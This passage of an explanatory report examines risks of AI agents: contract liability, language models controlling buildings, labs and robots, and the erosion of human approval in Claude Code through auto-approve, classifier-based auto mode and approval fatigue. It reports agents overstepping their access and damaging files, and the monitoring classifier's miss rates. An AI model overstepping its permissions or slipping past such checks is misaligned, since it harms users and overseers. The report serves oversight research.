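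| The supplier's software accepted, and nobody had reason to suspect a mistake | Probably not | $1,800 if the supplier resells the boxes at $38; $7,200 if it claims a lost profit of $8 a box; up to $36,000 if the cups carry the café's logo and nobody else will buy them |

On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the commitment would be R2 (compensable) if the café could cancel for a fixed fee, and R3 (hard to recover) if cancelling required the supplier's agreement or a court. The EU's 14-day right to return online purchases wouldn't apply, because it protects consumers and the café is a business.

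A private instruction to the agent never to order more than 150 boxes probably wouldn't release the café from a larger order, since the supplier couldn't have known about the limit. The café would be in a much stronger position if it had told the supplier in advance that a manager must confirm any order above 150, because an unconfirmed order for 1,000 would then give the supplier a clear reason to suspect a mistake.

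The café could also try to recover its loss from the company that sold it the agent. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law, and software contracts often limit them to the fees the customer has paid. If the café pays $50 a month and its contract limits claims to a year's fees, the café could recover at most $600.

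## Agents that command buildings, machines and robots

An agent that overheats a chemical tank or swings a robot arm into someone may do damage that can't be undone, whereas a supplier can usually resell the goods from an unwanted contract. Developers have published tools for moving robotic arms and navigating drones, and some calls in Anthropic's sample appeared to move reactive chemicals around laboratories. Even so, language models appear to rarely control physical equipment directly in routine use. The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are simulations, bench experiments and trials in which people or ordinary software could overrule the model.

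### Set points, controllers and interlocks

A set point is the target value for a control system, such as 22°C on a thermostat. Choosing the target and maintaining it are separate jobs. A person sets the temperature, and a controller switches the heating on and off to keep the room close to it.

In factories and waterworks, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs a fixed program in a loop. It reads the sensors, calculates what to do and operates the valves or motors, often many times a second. Its program follows the same rules every time, so engineers can test it thoroughly before relying on it.

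A safety interlock stops equipment in a dangerous condition, whatever the controller is doing. Suppose a tank has a set point of 60°C, its controller rejects any set point above 80°C, and an interlock with its own sensor cuts the power at 90°C. If an agent asks for 100°C, the controller rejects the request. If the controller's sensor breaks and reads 20°C, the controller keeps heating the tank, but the interlock still cuts the power at 90°C.

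The interlock works only if it is independent of both the controller and the agent. If it read the same broken sensor as the controller, it would fail too, and an agent that could change the 90°C limit could remove the protection. Interlocks also cover only the hazards engineers thought of. For example, a medicine that spoils at 70°C would be ruined without triggering either limit.

### Three ways to connect a language model

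The table shows what happens if a language model wrongly chooses 70°C for the same tank.

| Arrangement | What happens next | What can still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model advises an operator | The operator decides whether to enter the new set point | The operator, the controller's limit and the interlock |
| The model changes set points within limits | The controller accepts 70°C and heats the tank | The controller's limit and the interlock, though neither stops 70°C |
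| The model commands the equipment directly | The model switches the heater on and off itself | The interlock, if there is one |

An operator who accepts every suggestion without checking it turns the first arrangement into the second.

### Google's cooling system

The best-known example of AI controlling large equipment predates today's agents and did not use a language model. In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres. Managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, which cut cooling energy use by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

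In August 2018 Google let an AI system control the cooling at several data centres. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a system that human operators still supervised and that had to satisfy a set of safety constraints, although MIT Technology Review wrote that it was controlling the cooling "all by itself". According to the news site ITWeb, the system took readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting the constraints. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen actions.

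Those networks only predicted the behaviour of a cooling plant from its measurements. A language model can start work in a building it has no data about, and it can use information in words, such as a complaint that the room by the window is cold. However, it may answer the same question differently each time, and its training doesn't guarantee that its numbers make physical sense.

### One office in Yokohama

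The strongest test of a language model in a working building took place in a 322-square-metre office in Yokohama, Japan, where about 19 people worked on an average day. *Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to choose temperatures for seven heating and cooling units.

A preliminary test shows why the researchers didn't let the model act alone. They described four imaginary rooms to GPT-4 and asked it to cool them to 22°C by choosing how far to open each cooling valve.

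| Room temperature | Cooling GPT-4 chose, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 19°C | 30 |
| 20°C | 20 |
| 23°C | 20 |
| 25°C | 60 |

GPT-4 gave the coldest room more cooling than the room at 23°C, even though the coldest room was already three degrees below the target. Its valve settings varied a lot between trials, and it ranked the rooms consistently in only about 30% of them.

In the real trial, the prompt gave GPT-4 a range of 18°C to 26°C. Every two hours the system collected ten predictions and used the most common one for each unit. Using the most common prediction removes occasional odd answers, but not a mistake that the model makes most of the time. Human operators checked the settings and the office workers could apply them at the thermostats, so GPT-4 did more than advise on set points but did not fully control them.

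On days when GPT-4 worked without images of the office, electricity use was 47.92% lower than with the usual fixed setting of 23°C, and the workers' comfort scores improved by 26.36%. Running the system cost at most $3.62 a day. The main weakness is the comparison with a fixed setting, because GPT-4 often chose 19°C or 20°C, or switched units off, and a simple timer that did the same might have saved much of the energy. Sawada and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in a real office where model predictive control, which plans ahead using a mathematical model of the building, saved 40% over two months.

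The trial was also short, covering 30 weekdays in early 2024 split between the ordinary controller and two versions of the AI system. One version could switch off the heating while people were in the room, because it took no account of them unless they sent feedback. The other reduced this problem by using a map of where people were sitting, but it saved less energy (34.97%).

Little other evidence comes from real buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four reached the pilot stage, and none reported sustained operation. Of the 15 studies mainly about control, 12 used only simulations, one used past data, and two came from the Yokohama project. One of those 12 covered a hospital cooling system. Its developers called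 their work a field study, but they tested the system in a simulation calibrated to the hospital's equipment.

### Heaters, factories and the time a model needs

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) is a clearer example of direct control. Agents using OpenAI's models set the power of two heaters on TCLab, a small kit for teaching temperature control. One agent checked whether a proposed setting would bring the average temperature closer to the target, and another checked whether it was physically plausible, for example between 0 and 0.3 watts. After a fixed number of attempts, the system applied the best setting it had. Both checks were part of the agent system, so neither was an independent interlock, but heaters this small can't do much damage.

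The researchers also used an emulated version of the equipment, pausing it for 30 seconds at a time while the model computed its next action, which they could not do with a real boiler. Neubauer and colleagues report that the hospital system took about two seconds per decision, fast enough to choose which cooling machines to run over the next few minutes but too slow for equipment that needs several adjustments a second.

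A factory could avoid the delay by having a language model write a program that a PLC then runs without the model. Sawada and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which ChatGPT answered 100 prompts for industrial control code and could produce code with correct syntax. But a program with correct syntax can still open the wrong valve, and if nobody tests it first, the PLC can repeat the mistake on every cycle.

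There appears to be no well-documented public case of a language model directly controlling a factory in routine operation. But manufacturers rarely publish details of their control systems, so private cases may exist.

### A laboratory that runs GPT-5's experiments

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave a language model far more to do in a real laboratory by connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated lab in Boston (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They wanted to make a test protein more cheaply using the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones.

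GPT-5 designed each experiment by choosing what to mix and in what amounts. Ordinary code then checked the design against a list of available ingredients, permitted volumes and required control samples. Ginkgo's software translated the design into instructions for the robots, which mixed and measured the reactions. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next round. People mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials.

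After six rounds over six months, the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published result of $698. Both GPT-5 and the staff contributed to this reduction, as the staff improved the DNA template and the cell extract between rounds. GPT-5 also noted large differences between supposedly identical samples, and the staff then made the ingredients easier for the robots to dispense.

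The number of experiments is less certain, because Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates, while OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives more than 36,000 on 580 plates. On either count, this is the most extensive of these cases of a language model directing physical work. It was still a research project on one protein, and OpenAI acknowledges that people had to oversee ingredient handling and improvements to the procedure.

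The arrangement also limited the harm GPT-5 could do. Each reaction in the main experiments contained 20 microlitres, less than half a drop, so a bad mixture wasted only a little material and a place on a plate. When GPT-5 proposed new ingredients, the staff decided which to buy, so it couldn't introduce a dangerous chemical by itself. OpenAI says the ability to improve laboratory procedures may have implications for biosecurity. Limits on volume don't address that concern.

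### How often robots fail

*Butter-Bench* (2025) tested language models on household delivery tasks with a real robot. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average, compared with 95% for people. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 37% and GPT-5 30%. Every model except Llama 4 Maverick found a package at least some of the time, but none ever passed the test of noticing that someone was absent. The best score was 20% on waiting for a person to confirm that they had picked up the delivery. The last two tasks matter for safety because a robot working near people needs to know where they are and whether they have finished.

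The models in that test are now more than a year old. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested 18 model configurations on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each configuration appears to have tried each task ten times. The last column shows the total cost of the model calls divided by the number of successes.

| Task | Success rate | Model cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Put cream cheese and butter in a basket | 58% | $3 |
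| Turn on the stove and put a coffee pot on it | 33% | $8 |
| Put two coffee pots on the stove | 12% | $28 |
| Put a bowl in a drawer and close it | 7% | $46 |
| Two tasks that involve placing several objects | 0% | No successes |

These rates combine all 18 configurations, so the best one may have done considerably better. Most of the failures weren't caused by running out of time or calls. On the drawer task, at most 24 of the 167 failed attempts reached the limit.

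A robot that fails a task may do no harm, as when it leaves the butter in the kitchen, but one that turns on a real stove and then drops the coffee pot has left a hot burner unattended. Neither result shows what share of failures would have hurt someone or damaged something, which a factory or a care home would need to know.

### The case for deployment

One argument for using language models in buildings is that heating, ventilation and air conditioning account for about 38% of the energy buildings use worldwide, according to Neubauer and colleagues. Much of the equipment is old and poorly documented, and few people understand it. A language model can read manuals, maintenance records and complaints that a conventional controller can't use.

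Language models may also cope better when conditions change. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026), agents using GPT-5.6 Luna managed a simulated wheat field for 241 days. They did about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in the conditions the controller had trained on. When the researchers changed the weather, location and soil, the agents did substantially better than the controller and used a fraction of the water and fertiliser.

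The agents' safety check would not have stopped every mistake. One agent proposed an action, and a second could raise or lower the amount but not cancel the action. Fixed code then checked that the amount was within limits. If the first agent decided to fertilise a field that needed nothing, the second could at most reduce the dose.

The evidence for conventional control is stronger where the goal is clear and the measurements are good. In one simulation that Sawada and colleagues cite, ChatGPT cut a building's energy use by 16.8%, while a reinforcement-learning controller cut it by 24.1%. In another, GPT-4 did about as well as reinforcement learning but worse than model predictive control. Neubauer and colleagues say that a prompt alone can't enforce temperature or equipment limits. They favour using language models to interpret documents, support operators and suggest settings that a physics-based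 program checks.

Advice on diagnosing faults can also be wrong. Extra training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a standard test from 29.5% to nearly 100% for one type of ventilation equipment, but other types needed separate training. A technician who opens the wrong unit because of bad advice loses an hour. If an agent shut down the wrong unit by itself, people in the building would also lose ventilation.

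Deploying an agent is therefore easiest to justify when it only gives advice, or when it chooses set points for a slow system and ordinary code keeps them within a safe range. Direct control is harder to justify because a faster and more predictable controller usually exists.

### How far the documented cases go

| Case | Status | What the AI could change | Who or what could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
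| Google's data centres, 2018 (not a language model) | Routine operation | Cooling settings | Operators and the local control system |
| Yokohama office | Pilot | Target temperatures, or whether a unit was on | Operators and office workers |
| TCLab heaters | Bench experiment | Heater power | Presumably the researchers |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Six-month research project in a real laboratory | Reaction mixtures | Validation code and laboratory staff |
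| Butter-Bench | Controlled test with a real robot | The robot's actions | Presumably the researchers |
| LIBERO-10 | Simulation | A simulated robot arm | No physical risk |
| Wheat field | Simulation | Water and fertiliser | Code that limited the amounts |

The table includes only one case of routine operation, and it does not involve a language model. The evidence is most complete for buildings, because Neubauer and colleagues reviewed that field systematically, and weaker for factories and robots. The review could not have found unpublished commercial systems in any field.

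### Why physical harm differs from data loss

PocketOS got its bookings back because a copy of the data was as good as the original. But when a pump is destroyed, someone has to install a replacement, even if the owner keeps a spare, and the plant may stand idle until then. An injured person can receive treatment and money but may not fully recover.

Time also matters more. For a process that does harm at a steady rate, a rough estimate is:

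total harm = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the equipment) + harm that continues afterwards

Suppose an agent opens the wrong valve and a chemical escapes at 10 litres a second. If an operator takes 60 seconds to notice, the agent takes 30 seconds to produce a new command, and the valve takes five seconds to close, about 950 litres escape. An interlock that detects the leak within one second would limit the loss to about 60 litres. The figures are invented, but the example shows why an agent that always corrects its mistakes may still be too slow.

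The last term in the estimate can be the largest. Withdrawing a command doesn't put out a fire or stop a chemical reaction that has become hot enough to sustain itself. Fertiliser stays in the soil after the agent stops adding it, and the farmer may not learn how much the mistake cost until harvest. Slow processes give people more time to step in, but mistakes also take longer to notice. In the Yokohama office, the temperature changed so gradually that the system waited two hours between decisions.

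A 48-hour grace period like Railway's works for deleting a database because the deletion can usually wait, but a command to cool an overheating machine has to take effect right away. Stopping everything isn't always safe either, since switching off a pump may protect one tank while another overflows. Engineers therefore have to define a safe state for each process in advance and make sure the equipment can reach it without the agent.

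### Official guidance

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which offers guidance for the operators of power stations, waterworks and other critical infrastructure. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was one of its main authors. Operational technology means programmable systems, including programmable logic controllers (PLCs), that monitor or control physical equipment.

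The agencies' clearest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that a language model can mislead an operator by inventing plausible but false information. The second problem applies even when the model only gives advice.

The agencies accept some uses of AI in industry. Their guidance describes small predictive models that already run on some PLCs, for example to detect unusual readings. It places language models mainly in business networks, where they may analyse data exported from the plant. The agencies recommend sending data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back into the plant. This setup would also prevent an agent from issuing commands there.

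For systems that do influence equipment, CISA and its partners recommend:

- limiting active control by AI unless a person is involved
- setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control
- testing the AI away from live equipment first
- recording its actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.

Having a person involved gives little protection when a process moves faster than the person can react. The agencies warn that trouble can escalate before operators notice it, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment without it. A plant that plans to return to manual control therefore needs people who still practise it.

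The ban on safety decisions is also harder to apply than it looks, because production decisions can affect safety. Raising a tank's set point from 60°C to 70°C to speed up production is a safety decision if the contents give off flammable vapour at 65°C. An operator would have to work out which settings could become dangerous before giving an agent control of any of them. The guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't require operators to do this.

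## How permissions widen as people get used to an agent

The operators of a power station can decide in advance which settings an agent may change. In office work and programming, people more often widen an agent's permissions gradually, after it has worked for a while without doing harm. The best data on this comes from Claude Code, because Anthropic can follow whole sessions of its own product.

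### Auto-approval and interruptions

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could also turn on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

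More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

Both figures come from interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted to give the agent more freedom from the start. The published curves don't separate changes in each person's habits from changes in who is still in the data at 750 sessions.

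The default settings also explain part of the rise. Everyone started on manual approval, so people could only move towards auto-approve. Suppose 40% of users wanted auto-approve from the first day, but only half of them had found the setting within 50 sessions. Its use would rise from 20% to 40% as the rest found it, even if nobody trusted the agent more. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the shift may be people adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

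Approval settings also affect how often users interrupt. A user on manual approval can refuse a bad command when the prompt appears, but a user on auto-approve has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Some of the increase in interruptions from 5% to 9% has probably replaced refusals. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

### Handing approvals to a classifier

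In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier decides many of the approvals. The classifier is a separate use of a language model that allows or blocks each action before it happens. Anthropic describes the process as follows:

1. Claude Code allows some actions without consulting the classifier, such as reading files and editing those inside the project folder, where version control can usually restore them.
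2. For most other actions, including shell commands, the classifier makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking.
3. If this quick check flags the action, the classifier examines it again with more careful reasoning.
4. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

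The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. One reason it gave was that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%, but the two figures may cover different users. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

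A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. People would reject plans more often than requests even if they read both equally carefully, since plans also invite disagreement about taste and method.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each coding session, the research company running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

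Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so that decline is a difference between testers, and it is good evidence of fading attention only if the command's timing was random. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which gave them less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database. Even so, an 86% failure rate on obvious dangers is too high to be explained by the artificial setting alone.

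Humans refused only six commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back every prompt.

### How often the classifier errs

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious dangers shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases where Claude overstepped in work by Anthropic's staff | 52 | 17% |
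| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |

Anthropic ran these tests at different times and improved the classifier between them, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidents but also the least certain, because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a higher miss rate, 81%, in an independent test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. People might do badly on those scenarios too, but nobody appears to have tested this.

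The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about eight of those and about 40 harmless ones. A person who had to review all 48 blocks would soon learn that most were false alarms, which is a good reason to let the agent try another route before asking for review.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. People chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

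Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. But he points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent confirmation. Anthropic itself still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues note that people probably understate their own carelessness.

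In the same survey, though, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. If they do so in practice, they could approve most requests and still take reasonable care over the ones that matter most. The paid testers' results suggest that such care often fails by the time a dangerous request arrives.

Developers who review code carefully don't always review an agent's actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more prompts, so knowing about incidents probably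 doesn't itself make people careless.

Many prompts also give people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved auto-approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts. In one prompt, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The 80 reports don't show that auto-approval is more dangerous. They make up 28% of the total, and Claude Code users turned on full auto-approve in 20% to 40% of sessions. A similar share could therefore have appeared even if the setting made no difference.

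*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that agents had proposed to public software projects. Over seven months, their approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while they put less effort into comments. Their approval of human-written changes fell over the same period.

The rise could be justified if the agents' code had improved. Yu and colleagues controlled for calendar time, which makes that explanation less likely, and concluded that habit under a growing workload explains the rise better than well-founded trust alone. But the reviewers were judging finished code that they could still reject, so the result may not apply to commands that take effect immediately.

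A related problem is automation complacency, in which people watch a system less closely because it usually works. Research that Wu and colleagues cite found that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Developers who use a coding agent are normally busy with other tasks, since much of its appeal is that they can do something else while it runs.

Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve this. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approving each action or using an automated reviewer. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the day, and they explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

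### Normalization of deviance

Fatigue explains how one person stops reading prompts. In her study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can come to accept a danger it once took seriously. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets.

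Engineers had seen O-ring damage on earlier shuttle flights. They added a heat-resistant putty, and because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Geraghty's *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)* describes how a firm rule against launching below 53°F (12°C) also loosened into the vaguer view that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness".

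In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (1996) called this process the normalization of deviance. When a departure from what people first considered safe causes no harm, they treat it as normal and judge the next departure against the new standard.

She had expected to find violations, but told Times Higher Education that the actions were "completely consistent with NASA rules". Engineers and managers had developed a shared understanding of the seals that let them carry on despite repeated evidence of a problem. Her account is often mistaken for a story about rule-breaking.

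Turning on auto-approve breaks no rule either, so the absence of violations doesn't show that an organisation's standards have held. Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code, so that running without a person's approval, once the exception, is now normal, but it added a classifier as a substitute check and measured it against the old approval prompts. This would closely resemble the NASA case only if the classifier protected users less than the prompts did, and the published tests suggest that it protects them more against obvious dangers.

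### Rehberger's argument about AI

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025, in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. His argument has five parts:

1. Language models are unreliable, and an attacker can manipulate what they do.
2. A system that uses one therefore needs protection outside the model, such as a sandbox, minimal access and human oversight.
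3. Under competitive pressure, organisations skip these protections and treat the model's output as safe.
4. Usually nothing bad happens, and they mistake the absence of successful attacks for security.
5. They keep relaxing their standards, which sets them up for a disaster like Challenger.

The first premise is well supported, and Rehberger notes that the main AI companies acknowledge such weaknesses. The second premise follows for any agent that can do serious harm.

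There is now some evidence for the third. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. But some of these sessions may have run in a sandbox, where bypassing the checks can be reasonable. The figure also covers individual users, whereas Rehberger's argument is mainly about organisations.

A simple calculation supports the fourth premise. The best estimate from published coding sessions was one visible case of hard-to-reverse damage in about 1,900 sessions. At that rate, the chance of completing 750 sessions without one is:

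(1 − 1/1,900)^750 ≈ 67%

If the true risk were three times as high, about 31% of users would still reach 750 sessions without an incident. So a clean personal record is weak evidence that an agent is safe, though it probably feels convincing. It is even weaker evidence that the agent is safe from attacks, because an attacker may not have tried yet.

The fifth is a prediction. Willison shares the concern and forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents in 2026, but wrote in August that he very much hoped to be wrong. Standards can tighten after a smaller accident, as they did at Replit and Railway. Rehberger's argument is strongest where accidents are rare and severe, because people then get few small warnings.

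### Habit or active monitoring?

Anthropic instead interprets its data as showing that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching the agent's progress and stepping in when needed. Its main evidence is the rise in interruptions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents.

Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have needed to step in less, or may have been paying less attention.

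The reasons people gave for interrupting weaken Anthropic's case. In 32% of the 500,000 interruptions Anthropic sampled, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, although the list is incomplete and some corrections may have prevented one.

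*Coding Agent Interactions From Real Users in the Wild* found that users corrected the agent, reported failures or interrupted it in 44% of turns. People clearly pay attention to what agents produce, but much of this feedback comes after the agent has acted. The user can still undo a bad edit at that point, but it is too late to stop a payment.

The interruption rate alone can't show whether users are preventing harm, because it counts interruptions the same whether they come before or after an irreversible action. Suppose two groups of users each interrupt 90 of 1,000 turns, a rate of 9%, and each group's agents attempt eight irreversible actions. The first group stops six of the eight beforehand, while the second stops none and interrupts just after six of them.

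| What to measure | Result that would suggest active monitoring | Result that would suggest habit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of interruptions | Mostly before irreversible actions | Mostly after them |
| Actions that draw interruptions | Risky ones far more than harmless ones | Slow or annoying ones, whatever the risk |
| The same users over time | They stop more of the dangerous actions as they gain experience | They stop fewer |
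| Harmless imitations of dangerous commands in auto-approved sessions | Users usually stop them in time | Users seldom notice |

Anthropic could probably make the first two measurements from its Claude Code data, but it does not appear to have published them.

The evidence so far suggests that both readings are partly right. Experienced users supervise the direction and quality of the work, but this gives little protection against a single destructive command, which even an attentive user may have only seconds to stop. Auto mode also leaves fewer natural moments to check, because Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

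### Access that outlasts its task

An agent's access can also grow through permission creep, even when everyone stays alert. Someone creates a token that never expires, adds a permission for one job and leaves it in place, or connects another service because a task needs it. At PocketOS, for example, the agent found a token that Crane had created for another job.

Habitual approval and accumulated access need different remedies. Fewer, clearer prompts may restore a person's attention, but they don't revoke an old access token. Revoking the token protects the data even when nobody is paying attention. Access also remains when staff change, so a careful new employee can inherit an agent with permissions that nobody remembers granting.

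According to Anthropic's August figures, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had, by June 2026, created a standing rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command for an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. If those are shares of all users, nearly everyone with a rule has a very broad one. If they are shares of the people with rules, about 24% of all users have a very broad one.

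*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) explains that an "always allow" button removes a repetitive prompt but silently widens what the agent can do later. A user who clicks it while running one harmless script may be thinking only of that script. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

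Auto mode suspends the broadest rules but leaves them in the settings file, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode. The figures also cover only commands on the user's machine. There appear to be no public data on how many tokens, accounts and outside services a typical agent can reach, or how many it still needs.

Each new connection can add more risk than is apparent when it is considered alone, because an agent can carry information from one service to another. An agent that can read from two services and send through one has two possible routes for a leak. If it can read from five and send through three, it has 15.

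### Six months at a garden-tool shop

Suppose a small online shop starts using an agent for its weekly sales report. The shop and its figures are invented.

| Month | What changes | Why it seems reasonable | What a mistake could now do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a copy of the order records, and an employee approves each command | The owner wants a weekly report | Produce a wrong report |
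| 2 | The employee clicks "don't ask again" for Python | She has approved the same script 40 times | Delete files on her computer |
| 3 | The owner connects the shop's email | Customers want to know about late deliveries | Send customers false or private information |
| 4 | The owner adds a token that can change the live order database | The agent has to correct 300 addresses | Overwrite or delete live orders |
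| 5 | The owner lets the agent refund up to $50 per order | Customers are waiting days for small refunds | Pay out money the shop doesn't owe |
| 6 | The agent starts working overnight on auto-approve | Nobody is there to click | Do any of these things before anyone notices |

One evening in the sixth month, the owner asks the agent to refund customers whose orders arrived late. The agent misreads the date format and concludes that all 2,000 of the year's orders were late. By morning it has refunded $50 on each order, $100,000 in total, marked the orders as late in the live database, and emailed every customer an apology. In the first month, the same misreading would have put a wrong number in a report.

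The shop can restore the database from a backup, but it can't unsend the emails, and it would have to ask 2,000 customers for its money back. Every payment was within the $50 limit, and nobody had set a limit on the total.

No single decision looks reckless. The token was no longer needed once the addresses were correct, and deleting it in month four would have protected the order records but not the money. The change in month six gave the agent no new access, so a check that covered only new tokens and connections would have missed it. But the change let the agent use all its earlier permissions without the employee watching. The owner would have had a better chance of noticing the danger by reading the whole list of permissions before the first overnight run and asking whether an unwatched agent should have them all.

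## Software that stops an agent before an irreversible action

The paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands after approving many harmless ones, so people might make better decisions if a system asked for approval only for consequential actions. To ask less often safely, a gate (software that checks each tool call before it runs) has to predict which calls would be hard to undo.

### How a gate decides

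Waghmare and Sufi built a gate around their five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). It works in four steps:

1. **Look up the tool.** A registry gives each tool a class based on the broadest effect it can have. A tool with no entry and no trusted label counts as R4.
2. **Check the arguments.** Rules can lower the class for particular uses. For example, a file-editing tool that only previews a change has no effect.
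3. **Save the prior state, if possible.** If the operator's system confirms that it has saved a private file, an edit to that file can count as R1 (restorable). If the copy fails, the call keeps its original class.
4. **Allow, ask or refuse.** By default, the gate asks a person about R2, R3 and R4. It leaves R0 and R1 to the agent product's usual permission settings. Operators can also make it refuse the higher classes outright.

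The rules in step 2 have to describe safe uses narrowly, because a search for dangerous words would miss too many harmful actions. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that deletes it.

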